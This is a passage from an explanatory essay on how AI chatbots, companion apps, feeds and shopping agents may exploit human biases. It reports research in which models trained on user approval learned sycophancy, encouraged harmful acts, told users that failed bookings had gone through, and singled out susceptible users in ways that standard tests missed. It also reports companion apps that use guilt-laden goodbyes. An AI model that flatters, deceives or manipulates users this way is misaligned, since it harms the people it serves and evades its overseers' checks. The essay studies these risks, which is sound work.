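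The strategies and models that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few points, these comparisons could have missed a moderate relationship. But Hackenburg and colleagues also found that opinions changed mainly among people who did not support the petition beforehand, while signatures came mainly from people who did. Supporters who haven't signed are already convinced and need a reason to sign now, which is why a plan can help where another statistic doesn't.

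Facts may still lead people to act if they are about the action itself. In the last of the experiments with expert persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to explain what individual donations achieve, and it raised 14.7 pence more per person than professional canvassers did. Participants rated the AI higher than the canvassers on every persuasive mechanism the researchers asked about, including emotion and commitment, so it isn't clear that the information caused the difference. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

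An opinion scale can miss the effect of a bias on purchases, because a tactic can change what people do without changing what they believe. If researchers had asked the phone shopper to rate the $25 plan before and after she saw the ticked box, her rating might not have changed, even though she bought the plan. A scale could also miss the effect of a tedious cancellation form or a companion app that pleads with users to stay.

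In the closest test so far, Akbulut and colleagues gave participants chances to donate, invest or spend a bonus. Their eight cues did not significantly raise financial commitments on any topic. But all eight were things a chatbot can say, and they did not include defaults, anchors or the order of options. To test those, researchers would need an assistant that sells real products and makes the same arguments to every customer, while they vary which plan it selects in advance and which price it mentions first.

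## How training for approval or engagement can produce manipulation

In the experiments with hidden goals, researchers told a chatbot which choices to steer people toward. A chatbot can also learn to exploit a bias that nobody told it about, if training rewards it for approval or continued use. People approve of some answers because they are helpful and others because they are flattering, and training encourages both if the reward doesn't distinguish between them.

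### What the training formula rewards

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It looks for the model with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. A number β sets the size of the penalty (it has nothing to do with the β of present bias). The ideal solution has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

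The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the results until they add up to 1.

Suppose a user asks about his business plan, which has a serious flaw. The accurate answer explains the flaw, and raters give it 8 points for usefulness and 0 for flattery. The flattering answer praises his vision and mentions the flaw in passing. It gets 6 points for usefulness and 3 for flattery, so its total is 9 rather than 8. If the model was equally likely to give either answer before training, training makes the odds of the flattering one exp(1/β) to 1. With β at 1, the odds are 2.7 to 1, and the model flatters 73% of the time. With β at 0.25, which means a weaker penalty, the odds are 55 to 1, and it flatters 98% of the time. If the raters had rewarded only usefulness, training with β at 0.25 would have reduced flattery to 0.03%.

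The outcome is sensitive to the weight given to flattery. At half the weight, the flattering answer would score 7.5, below the alternative, and with β at 0.25 the model would choose it only 12% of the time. The outcome also depends on how often the model flattered before training, because training multiplies the existing odds. At the original weight and the same β, a model that initially flattered 1% of the time would end up doing so 36% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to a reward model that predicts belief change instead of approval.

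In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, and for each one generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Agreement scored higher on average for 30 to 40% of the questions. When they then picked the highest-scoring of several drafts, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. Selecting for approval can therefore make replies to some questions more sycophantic, even though approval favours the truth on most.

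Shapira and colleagues also suspect that ratings are more biased when the person who asked the question rates the answer, because that person may hold the misconception in the question. They haven't tested this, but if they are right, thumbs-up buttons are a worse source of reward than paid raters who judge answers to other people's questions.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far this can go. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers retrained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings:

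- **Therapy:** users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and liked encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
- **Booking:** the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this. The model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.
- **Advice:** users were unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings later if they tried it and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the risks.
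- **Politics:** users revealed their opinions in their questions. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion.

In these settings, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by letting only 2% of users do so, while the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to recognise the 2% from their background descriptions and encouraged only them, even when they were not described as gullible. A large sensible majority offers little protection because the formula applies to each prompt separately. If the model can tell from a prompt what kind of person wrote it, the best-scoring policy treats each kind differently.

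Such targeting is hard to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% of users susceptible, probably because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour. Removing harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings but backfired in the booking task. The model stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of their trips, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

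The simulation shows what happens when a model is trained on exploitable feedback, but not how many real people give such feedback. The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harmful behaviour, and they concede that the advice setting was unrealistic. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much further.

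Evidence from real users partly fills this gap. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* describes an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. In rare cases the conversation undermined the user's decision-making, and those users at first rated these conversations positively. Some real users therefore rate harmful conversations positively, and in the simulation a small minority of such users was enough to produce manipulation.

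### Hearts and thumbs from real users

Meta has trained a chatbot on approval from real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built a reward model to predict which replies Meta AI users would give a heart. They added its score to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, then tested the resulting models on users. The version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than one trained without them. Users gave about one heart per 1,000 messages, so the increase was roughly one extra heart per 3,600 messages. The model's tone also became bubblier, and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell.

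When training put too much weight on hearts, the model also began ending its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". People often leave a heart as they close a conversation, so the reward model predicts that a reply that sounds like a goodbye will earn one. Han and colleagues had not asked for goodbyes, and these were harmless, but the model raised its score by using a human habit. If Meta had rewarded longer conversations, the same goodbyes would have lowered its score.

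A more serious case came in late April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

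OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a tentative explanation. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Similarly, in the business-plan example, a moderate change in the weight on flattery changes which answer scores higher.

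OpenAI's checks before release failed for a related reason. Users in a trial liked the new version, but a trial that measures approval can't show that a model has become too good at winning it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and followed the users' judgment.

### How much of sycophancy comes from approval

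Other evidence suggests that training for approval is only part of the cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examined three small open models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. Each model was trained first to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and finally on preferences between pairs of answers. Before preference training, the models already scored at least 92% as high on three tests of sycophancy as they did afterward. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

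The example answers increased social sycophancy (affirming users and their self-image) the most, raising the score by 27 to 35 points. Because developers choose these examples, Yang and colleagues hold developers more responsible than the public's taste for flattery.

This is evidence against approval being the only source of sycophancy, but it doesn't rule out thumbs-up ratings as a cause. Unlike GPT-4o, none of the three models is known to have been trained on live ratings from its own users. Example answers can also pass on an older model's habits, since OpenAI says existing models write some of the examples it uses. If approval training made those models flattering, the next model could learn flattery by imitating their answers before it received any ratings.

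### What flattering advice does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) tested 11 models on requests for personal advice. One set came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had decided that the person was in the wrong, but the models still affirmed what the person had done in 51% of cases.

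Three experiments with 2,405 people followed. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed them about as often as commercial models do or was willing to disagree. People who talked to the affirming version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined being in a quarrel. Neither a machine-like tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI made a significant difference.

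Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) suggest how this works in an early version of the paper. The affirming chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or how that person might see it. Users had told only their own side, so nothing in the conversation corrected their account. People still rated the affirming replies as better and were more willing to use that chatbot again. Training the next model on this kind of feedback would teach it to flatter.

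These experiments measured intentions, so it is unclear how many apologies the chatbot prevented. They also compared two chatbots without including a group that used no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) included such a group in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* and got a more reassuring result. They had 1,500 people make ten decisions each, drawn from 30 kinds, such as how to invest or how much to give to a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding.

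The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. But people who talked to it moved away from that leaning, and those who had started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who got no advice. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the opposite. Apparently even a sycophantic chatbot mentioned enough considerations people had overlooked to change their views. A version instructed to be more sycophantic lost much of this benefit, but it didn't push people further apart than no advice did.

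In both studies, more sycophancy made advice worse. Their results differ on whether sycophantic advice is worse than no advice, and the subject probably matters. A chatbot can tell a user facts about investing even while it flatters him. In a quarrel, the other person has most of the facts the user is missing, and the user's self-respect is at stake.

They also differ on what users want. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people considered the extra-sycophantic version less useful and enjoyed it less. That version flattered far more than commercial models do, while the one in the quarrel experiment flattered about as much. People may like moderate flattery but find more of it annoying. If so, training on approval would increase flattery only to that moderate level, which could still be high enough to distort someone's view of a quarrel.

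### How sycophantic models are in 2026

Measured rates range from zero to nearly 90%, largely because researchers count different things.

| Models | What counted as sycophancy | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, in real requests for guidance | Giving in when challenged, undeserved praise, not speaking frankly | 9% overall, 25% on relationships, 38% on spirituality |
| Three small open models | Dropping a correct answer when the user objects | 43–68% |
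| Three small open models | Validating users, avoiding direct advice or accepting their premises | 74–87% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, on ten prompts | Validating the user's feelings | 80%, compared with 30% for people |
| Recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Older tests, such as accepting a false premise | 0% in 22 of 24 results |

The first row comes from an Anthropic analysis quoted by Willison (2026) and is the only one based on ordinary use, in conversations from March and April 2026. Anthropic reports that its later model Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when people asked about relationships, after the company changed its training data. An automatic classifier made these judgments. The two rows on open models give the final scores from Yang and colleagues' study.

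The last two rows come from *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) and help explain the spread. Recent models have nearly stopped making the errors that older tests measure, but they still validate people far more than people validate each other. Validation isn't always a fault, however. Someone who has just lost a parent may need it more than frank advice.

Small changes in method also change the results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that a model's measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of making a claim, and warns that researchers rarely check automatic judges against human opinion. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that the same models reply differently in chatbot apps than through the developer interface, so a test of one may not describe what users of the other see.

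It is unclear whether sycophancy is increasing. Vladimir Gubailovsky's *Прогресс языковых моделей* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a Stanford study in which almost half of the known weaknesses of language models disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but sycophancy got worse. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), Google's Gemini models became slightly more sycophantic from version 2.0 to 2.5 and returned to the earlier level in 3.0. Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear trend across 54 models. The rise and fall at Google, like the halved rate at Anthropic, suggests that sycophancy depends more on developers' choices than on a model's capability.

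### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or partners, and most earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how these chatbots respond when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user 200 times in each of six popular apps, chatting for four exchanges and then saying it was leaving.

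In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The most common tactic was to suggest that users were leaving too soon. Others made users feel guilty for abandoning the chatbot or hinted that they would miss something. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, never used emotional manipulation.

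De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Further messages |
|---|---|---|
| A plain, friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
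| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A plea that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

The hint kept people writing by making them curious. The other replies mostly drew extra messages by making people angry enough to answer back. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the extra time. Guilt may have had no effect because participants had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes, and someone who has confided in one for a year might well feel guilty about leaving. Many people answered out of politeness. Among those who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

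An extra minute or so is a small harm, and the tactic can only work on people who say goodbye. In the three sets of conversations the researchers examined, 12% to 23% contained a farewell, though the share was above half among some of the longest conversations. In another experiment, manipulative replies made people more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the chatbot was needy or coercive.

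### Whether anyone designed it

The audit doesn't show why the apps behave this way. A company may have instructed its chatbot to keep people talking. Training on engagement may have made the chatbot clingy, or it may be imitating clingy lovers in the stories it was trained on. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, some of which users may have written to be possessive. Flourish didn't show the behaviour, which fits the idea that a company's aims matter, but this doesn't tell us whether the other companies' instructions called for it or it arose without them.

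Chai is a useful case because its training is partly public. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Robert Irvine and colleagues reported that choosing replies with a reward model trained on users' behaviour lengthened Chai's conversations by up to 70%. Yet Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes among the five apps audited. Its system may have changed by the time of the audit, but training for engagement evidently doesn't have to produce manipulative goodbyes, and could also keep people talking through better stories.

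An investigator with access to a company's systems could often tell whether manipulation was designed or learned. Designed manipulation usually leaves a written trace, such as a system prompt, a script or a character description, and should mostly disappear when someone deletes that text, whereas learned manipulation remains. To find the source of learned manipulation, the investigator would compare copies of the model from before and after each stage of training, as Yang and colleagues did for sycophancy, and check which replies the reward model scores highly.

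Many cases combine a target that people chose with a tactic that the model learned. Meta's staff decided to reward heart reactions, and its model learned to say goodbye because that earned them. OpenAI's staff decided to count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its model then flattered users.

### Feeds ranked by engagement

Social media feeds have worked this way for longer than chatbots have, and on a larger scale. A ranking algorithm predicts which posts a person will click, watch or share, and puts those first. Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that this favours quick emotional reactions over considered judgment. Quick reactions are more frequent and more alike across people, so they are easier to predict. The algorithm then shows more of what provoked them, people react again, and the new reactions become training data.

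The best evidence comes from comparing a feed ranked by engagement with a chronological one. Lerman cites research by Smitha Milli and colleagues, who made this comparison on Twitter and found that ranking by engagement amplified divisive posts. Users had clicked on political posts like the ones the algorithm picked for them, but when asked what they wanted to see, they did not prefer those posts. Present bias creates a similar gap when a person plans to stop scrolling and then watches one more video.

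Feeds may also single out vulnerable people, as the model did in the therapy simulation. Lerman describes evidence from short-video platforms that users at risk of eating disorders get more recommendations about extreme dieting. An algorithm can do this without any concept of an eating disorder, using only a record of who keeps watching. But people at risk may also search for such videos themselves, and researchers still dispute how much social media harms mental health.

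A chatbot can write a new reply for each person and adjust to their answers, while a feed can only choose among existing posts. This gives a chatbot trained on engagement more ways to exploit a bias. Its tactics are also easier to examine than the order of posts in a feed, because the conversation leaves a transcript of everything the chatbot wrote.

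## Why AI systems do not yet exploit biases systematically

A companion app that pleads with every user who says goodbye is exploiting people crudely, because it treats them all alike. Systematic exploitation of biases would take four steps:

1. Infer which bias affects a particular person.
2. Choose a tactic that matches it.
3. Measure how much the tactic changes what the person does.
4. Repeat this with large numbers of people and keep what works.

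Suppose the phone company's assistant detected that the shopper rarely changes preselected options, while another customer tends to buy when stock is low. It would tick the $25 box for the shopper and show the other customer a low-stock notice, then check how many customers like each of them bought the plan. The assistant would need only a statistical link between customers' past behaviour and which tactics lead them to buy, so a company could exploit biases this way without any of its staff knowing.

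### Which steps companies already perform

| Step | Social media feeds | Online shops | Chatbots with advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infer the bias | Predict what a person will watch, which may reflect a bias | Predict what a customer will buy | Infer the topic and purpose of a chat |
| Match a tactic | Choose the next post for each person | Mostly look for the layout that sells best on average | Choose an ad for each chat |
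| Measure the gain | Clicks and viewing time | Sales, often in randomised tests | Clicks and purchases |
| Repeat at scale | Yes | Yes | Yes |

AI systems routinely measure which tactics work and repeat them, but they don't routinely match tactics to a person's biases. Among commercial systems, feeds come closest. If someone keeps watching videos after she meant to stop, the feed has in effect found her present bias, although its records would look much the same if it had only found videos she likes. Nobody has publicly shown a commercial AI system that infers people's biases and picks tactics to suit them. Researchers have come nearer in simulation. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that learned to recognise the few simulated users who would reward bad advice. There are several proposed explanations for why companies haven't done the same, and some are much better than others.

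### Small effects can still pay

One explanation is that biases are not worth exploiting because their effects are too small and depend too much on context. The effects do tend to be small and context-dependent. The average nudge in American government trials changed behaviour by only 1.4 percentage points, and many tactics that work in one setting fail in another.

But a small effect can be worth a lot to a large company. If a tactic persuades one more person in every hundred to buy, and 100 million people see it, the company makes a million extra sales. So small effects don't explain why a large company would hold back from using such tactics, and customers might not notice effects that small.

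A better reason is that the effect of each tactic depends on context. A countdown that sells concert tickets may do nothing for insurance, so a company has to test each tactic again for each product. This is an obstacle for a small shop, but a platform with hundreds of millions of users can mostly overcome it by running more tests.

### How much data it takes to find a weakness

Measuring what works on one particular person is much harder than measuring what works on average. To compare two versions of a page, a company needs roughly this many people in each group:

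*n* = 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / δ²

Here *p* is the share who would buy anyway and δ is the increase the company wants to detect, both written as fractions. The difference between two groups has a standard error of √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the true difference has to be about 2.8 times that for a test to have an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance. Setting δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives a factor of 2 × 2.8², which rounds to the 16 in the formula.

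If half of customers would buy anyway, detecting an increase of 1 percentage point takes 16 × 0.25 / 0.01², or 40,000 people per group. A large platform can easily find that many. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* puts ChatGPT's weekly audience at more than 1.2 billion people, and the 80,000 people in the two groups would be about one in 15,000 of that audience.

At one comparable purchase a week, the shopper would need over 1,500 years to make 80,000 purchases. A year of her purchases, half with the tactic and half without, would reliably reveal only an effect of about 39 points or more. A video feed, unlike a shop, could realistically collect enough data on one person in weeks or months. Someone who watches 200 short videos a day makes 3,200 choices in 16 days, which would be enough to detect a 5-point effect if each choice were independent of the last. Because the choices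 aren't independent, the feed would need somewhat longer.

A shop can narrow the gap by pooling data from similar people, such as everyone who has forgotten to cancel several free trials. To learn that a tactic works 1 percentage point better on these customers than on others, it would need about 320,000 people. This is four times as many as before, because the shop is comparing two differences, each with its own error. A large platform could still do this, but the result would apply to the shopper only to the extent that she resembles the group.

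Companies can also act on weaker evidence than scientists want. Suppose two tactics each raise purchases by 6 points on average, but their effects vary independently across customers, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. A shop that knew which tactic worked better on each customer would gain 8.8 points on average. If it instead tried each tactic on 26 of a customer's purchases and kept whichever did better, it would pick the better one only about 65% of the time but still gain about 7.3 points on later purchases.

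So the measurement problem makes personal exploitation less profitable, but not impossible. In this example, using either tactic on everybody produces 6 of the 7.3 points of gain. That may be the best explanation of why shops focus on finding the best average layout.

### When facts would lose the sale

Companies may have little reason to risk a scandal by exploiting biases, because the experiments on changing opinions suggest that plain information works as well.

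This holds only for a company that has accurate, relevant facts in its product's favour. No such fact favours the $25 plan for a shopper who uses little data, so a company that informed the shopper honestly would lose the sale. The incentive to exploit biases is therefore greatest for products that people wouldn't choose if they understood them. Experiments that assign a chatbot one side of a political question are weak evidence about these products, because both sides of such a question usually have real arguments.

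A pre-ticked box also works on people who never read an argument, and it takes no effort to add. Facts were less effective than several psychological strategies at getting people to act.

### What developers hold back

Developers train and instruct their models not to manipulate users, and OpenAI has also tried to keep advertisers from influencing ChatGPT's answers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the advertising system uses different models and code from the system that writes the replies. If so, an advertiser can't pay for a more favorable recommendation in the answer.

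Training has limits, though. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both pursued hidden goals when researchers told them to in a system prompt, so training doesn't reliably stop a model from steering customers when a business asks it to. It also doesn't affect the page around the chat, where a designer can tick a box by default without involving the model. And OpenAI's training on user ratings unintentionally made ChatGPT flattering in 2025. Developers' restraint probably explains why ordinary chatbots seldom push people towards particular products, but not why shops and feeds, which can steer people without a language model, haven't gone further in exploiting biases.

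### What exploitation could cost a company

Users can resist manipulation. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that most consumers don't trust AI enough to let it spend their money. Manipulative goodbyes also made people more inclined to leave a companion app. But people may not act on the distrust they report. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that by late October 2026, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, Meta's shopping and errands agent. That is under 3% of the two countries' combined population, so there may be real demand for such agents even if most people distrust them.

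Competitors can publicly attack a company for its methods. *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, a paper by Snyder from an advertising industry body, says that when OpenAI announced ads in ChatGPT, its biggest rivals presented themselves as ad-free and ran Super Bowl commercials that called advertising a threat to honest conversation. The campaign doesn't seem to have done much damage. Six weeks after the ad test began, OpenAI updated *Testarea reclamelor în ChatGPT* (2026), the Romanian edition of its announcement, to report no effect on its measures of consumer trust. It didn't explain what those measures were.

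Legal costs can be much larger. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle with 48 American states over social media's effects on teenagers' mental health. Veiga reports that the resulting charge of $9.89 billion was slightly more than Meta's profit for the quarter. The case concerned social media feeds and teenagers, but the size of the settlement gives other companies a reason not to exploit their users at scale.

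All these costs depend on somebody finding out. A user who buys a plan she doesn't need may never blame the ticked box, and the evidence a court needs is usually in the company's own records. These costs therefore discourage blatant manipulation more than they discourage small effects spread over millions of people.

### Advertising enters the conversation

Several of these restraints are weakening because companies have begun to use chatbots to sell things. OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By the end of August the ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and by late October over 100,000 advertisers had used them in up to 89 countries.

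EconoTimes describes how the system picks an ad. Software turns the conversation into search queries and numerical summaries to find matching ads. A language model also reads the chat and suggests ads. The system then checks whether each ad is allowed, relevant and likely to interest the user, and an auction determines which ad appears and at what price. The ad appears under the reply with a label. Unless the user turns personalisation off, the system can also use her past chats and reactions to earlier ads.

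OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that advertisers can pay to have the system look for likely buyers, and that the system reports clicks and purchases back to them. Clicks are a poor measure of influence because some people would have bought the product anyway. OpenAI is therefore exploring experiments that compare regions, *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports. If sales rise more where an ad runs than where it doesn't, the ad probably caused the difference. Such experiments would be a sound way to measure the gain from a tactic.

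As far as outsiders can tell, the system infers what a person wants, not how her judgment errs. Someone who asks about recipes gets an ad for meal kits. OpenAI also tries to keep ads away from sensitive subjects and emotionally vulnerable users. This requires software that identifies when a user is vulnerable, which is close to the first step in exploiting her. A less careful company could use the same information to target vulnerable users with ads.

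A newer ad format brings advertisers closer to the conversation. In September OpenAI announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* that it was testing Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks on an ad chat with a business's sponsored agent. The business can give the agent its own instructions, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI tests a ChatGPT ad format* (2026). This resembles the experiments in which a chatbot had a goal of its own, except that the user has clicked on an ad and can guess the goal. OpenAI's promise of independence concerns ChatGPT's answers, whereas a sponsored agent exists to promote its sponsor.

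Meta went further than OpenAI in one respect. In December 2025 it began using people's conversations with its AI chatbot to personalise ads on Facebook and Instagram, and users couldn't opt out (Fortune, 2025). At first, the change didn't apply in Britain, the European Union or South Korea. Facebook's revised privacy policy covers users' prompts, the replies they get and their feedback on them, according to *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025).

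### Agents that remember and buy

Long-term memory could solve part of the problem of measuring a person's biases. A shop needs years of purchase records to infer that a customer forgets to cancel subscriptions, but she may tell a chatbot that she always forgets. An assistant that remembers this can use it months later, for her benefit or against her. People don't know all their own biases, and some of what they say about themselves is wrong, but one frank sentence could still be better evidence than a year of purchases.

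Agents can also complete the purchase. According to Constantin's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (2026), Muse compares products, books travel, makes payments and offers unprompted suggestions. OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, make travel arrangements and handle other tasks, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Since November, some American subscribers have been able to let Dots shop for them through a payment service called ChatGPT Wallet.

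How companies earn money from these agents will affect whom the agents serve. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps complete a sale, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Meta would earn no fee if Muse told the phone shopper to keep her old plan. If the fee is a share of the price, Meta would earn more if she chose the $25 plan than the $15 one. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects Muse to earn more per user than Meta's apps, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026). OpenAI takes no cut of purchases for now, according to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026).

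An incentive isn't evidence that a company acts on it, and the known instructions for Muse are mixed. *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants* (Rijo, 2026) describes the shopping instructions that Profound, which sells software for tracking how AI agents treat brands, says it extracted from Muse in September. The first instruction is to save the shopper money. But Muse must also fill the top five places with well-known sellers, drop products priced far above or below the usual range, and by default look at no more than three shops on the open web. Only products in Meta's own catalogue can be bought inside the chat.

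These rules are choice architecture, and most shoppers will never learn what Muse left out. Dropping very cheap products could protect a shopper from scams or make her miss a bargain. But the rules don't depend on the individual shopper's weaknesses, so they aren't systematic exploitation.

Meta (2026) also promises that Muse won't share people's conversations with Meta's advertising systems, and it lets users tell Muse to forget things. Constantin points out that this promise is a policy, which Meta could technically break until it releases a version of Muse whose data it can't read.

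Both companies require the user to approve every purchase. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) notes that this applies even when she has connected a shop and saved a card. Approval protects her from a purchase she didn't want at all, but less from a poor choice among phone plans, because the screen shows the plan she is about to buy and not the ones the agent rejected. If the agent is usually right, she may also stop checking, as people do with other automated advice. OpenAI expects that users will eventually hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending or type of product.

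Buying agents could also make people harder to exploit. An agent can complete a long cancellation form that a shopper might abandon, and it can untick a box she would have missed. This could protect her from many shops' tricks while making her more dependent on the company that provides the agent. For now, many businesses block agents. Amazon stops them from buying on its site, and United Airlines said in November that it would block them from booking tickets.

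### Whether the danger is already here

Some people who work on AI risk think systematic exploitation of biases began years ago. Since at least 2023 they have argued that social media feeds record millions of people's reactions in one controlled setting, so an algorithm can try combinations of posts until it finds one that changes minds, even if no psychologist has thought of it. They suspect, for example, that feeds make an idea embarrassing by showing it mostly when foolish or disreputable people voice it. They conclude that anyone who thinks human minds are safe should have to prove it.

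The part of the theory about algorithms is sound. Dezfouli's adversary found tactics that nobody had given it, and platforms have far more data than those experiments did. But this shows only that a platform could look for such tactics. The suspected cases have ordinary explanations, since disreputable people take up all kinds of ideas without help from an algorithm. If supporters treat the lack of evidence as a sign that the manipulators hide well, no observation could count against the theory.

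Ginis, a physicist and mathematician, and Klein, a co-founder of the group Public AI, make a more careful case. They compare today's dark patterns and mass testing to guessing a password by trying every combination. They expect that systems will soon predict which messages work on whom, when and why, because general improvements in AI also make it better at influencing people, even if no one trains it for that. Persuasion experiments support this reasoning, since a later version of GPT-4o changed more opinions than an earlier one. But their forecast depends on AI knowing a particular person's biases, which is a different ability from arguing well.

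Others with similar worries point out that the people harmed so far are often children, the elderly or people with mental health problems, and expect the harm to spread to other groups as models improve. This view fits the evidence on feeds and eating disorders better than the idea that everyone is already under control. But it's unclear how far the harm will spread, because a tactic that works on someone in a crisis may have little effect on other people.

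In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, the Oxford researcher Simon (2026) doubts that chatbots will persuade people as well in ordinary life as they do in experiments. Experimenters pay people to talk to a chatbot, but a campaign has to win their attention first, which is expensive. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. A saving of a quarter to a half would be useful to campaigns, but it wouldn't transform politics.

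Simon's argument is convincing for political campaigns but weaker for shopping. People ask ChatGPT or Muse what to buy, so the company already has the attention that a campaign has to pay for. Shoppers also often lack the firm opinions that make voters hard to persuade. If AI systems do come to exploit biases systematically, they are more likely to start with purchases than with elections.

### What missing evidence can tell us

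Few outsiders could check whether a company exploits its users' biases. OpenAI gives advertisers only totals, such as the number of clicks, so even they can't see which users the system chose or why. By the same sample-size formula, a regulator would need records of about 80,000 people to demonstrate an effect of 1 percentage point, and the company holds those records.

How much the lack of reports should reassure us depends on how likely we would be to hear about exploitation if it were happening. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a company exploits biases. If outsiders would have discovered the exploitation 80% of the time, hearing nothing should lower her estimate to 17%. If they would have discovered it only 10% of the time, her estimate should fall only to 47%.

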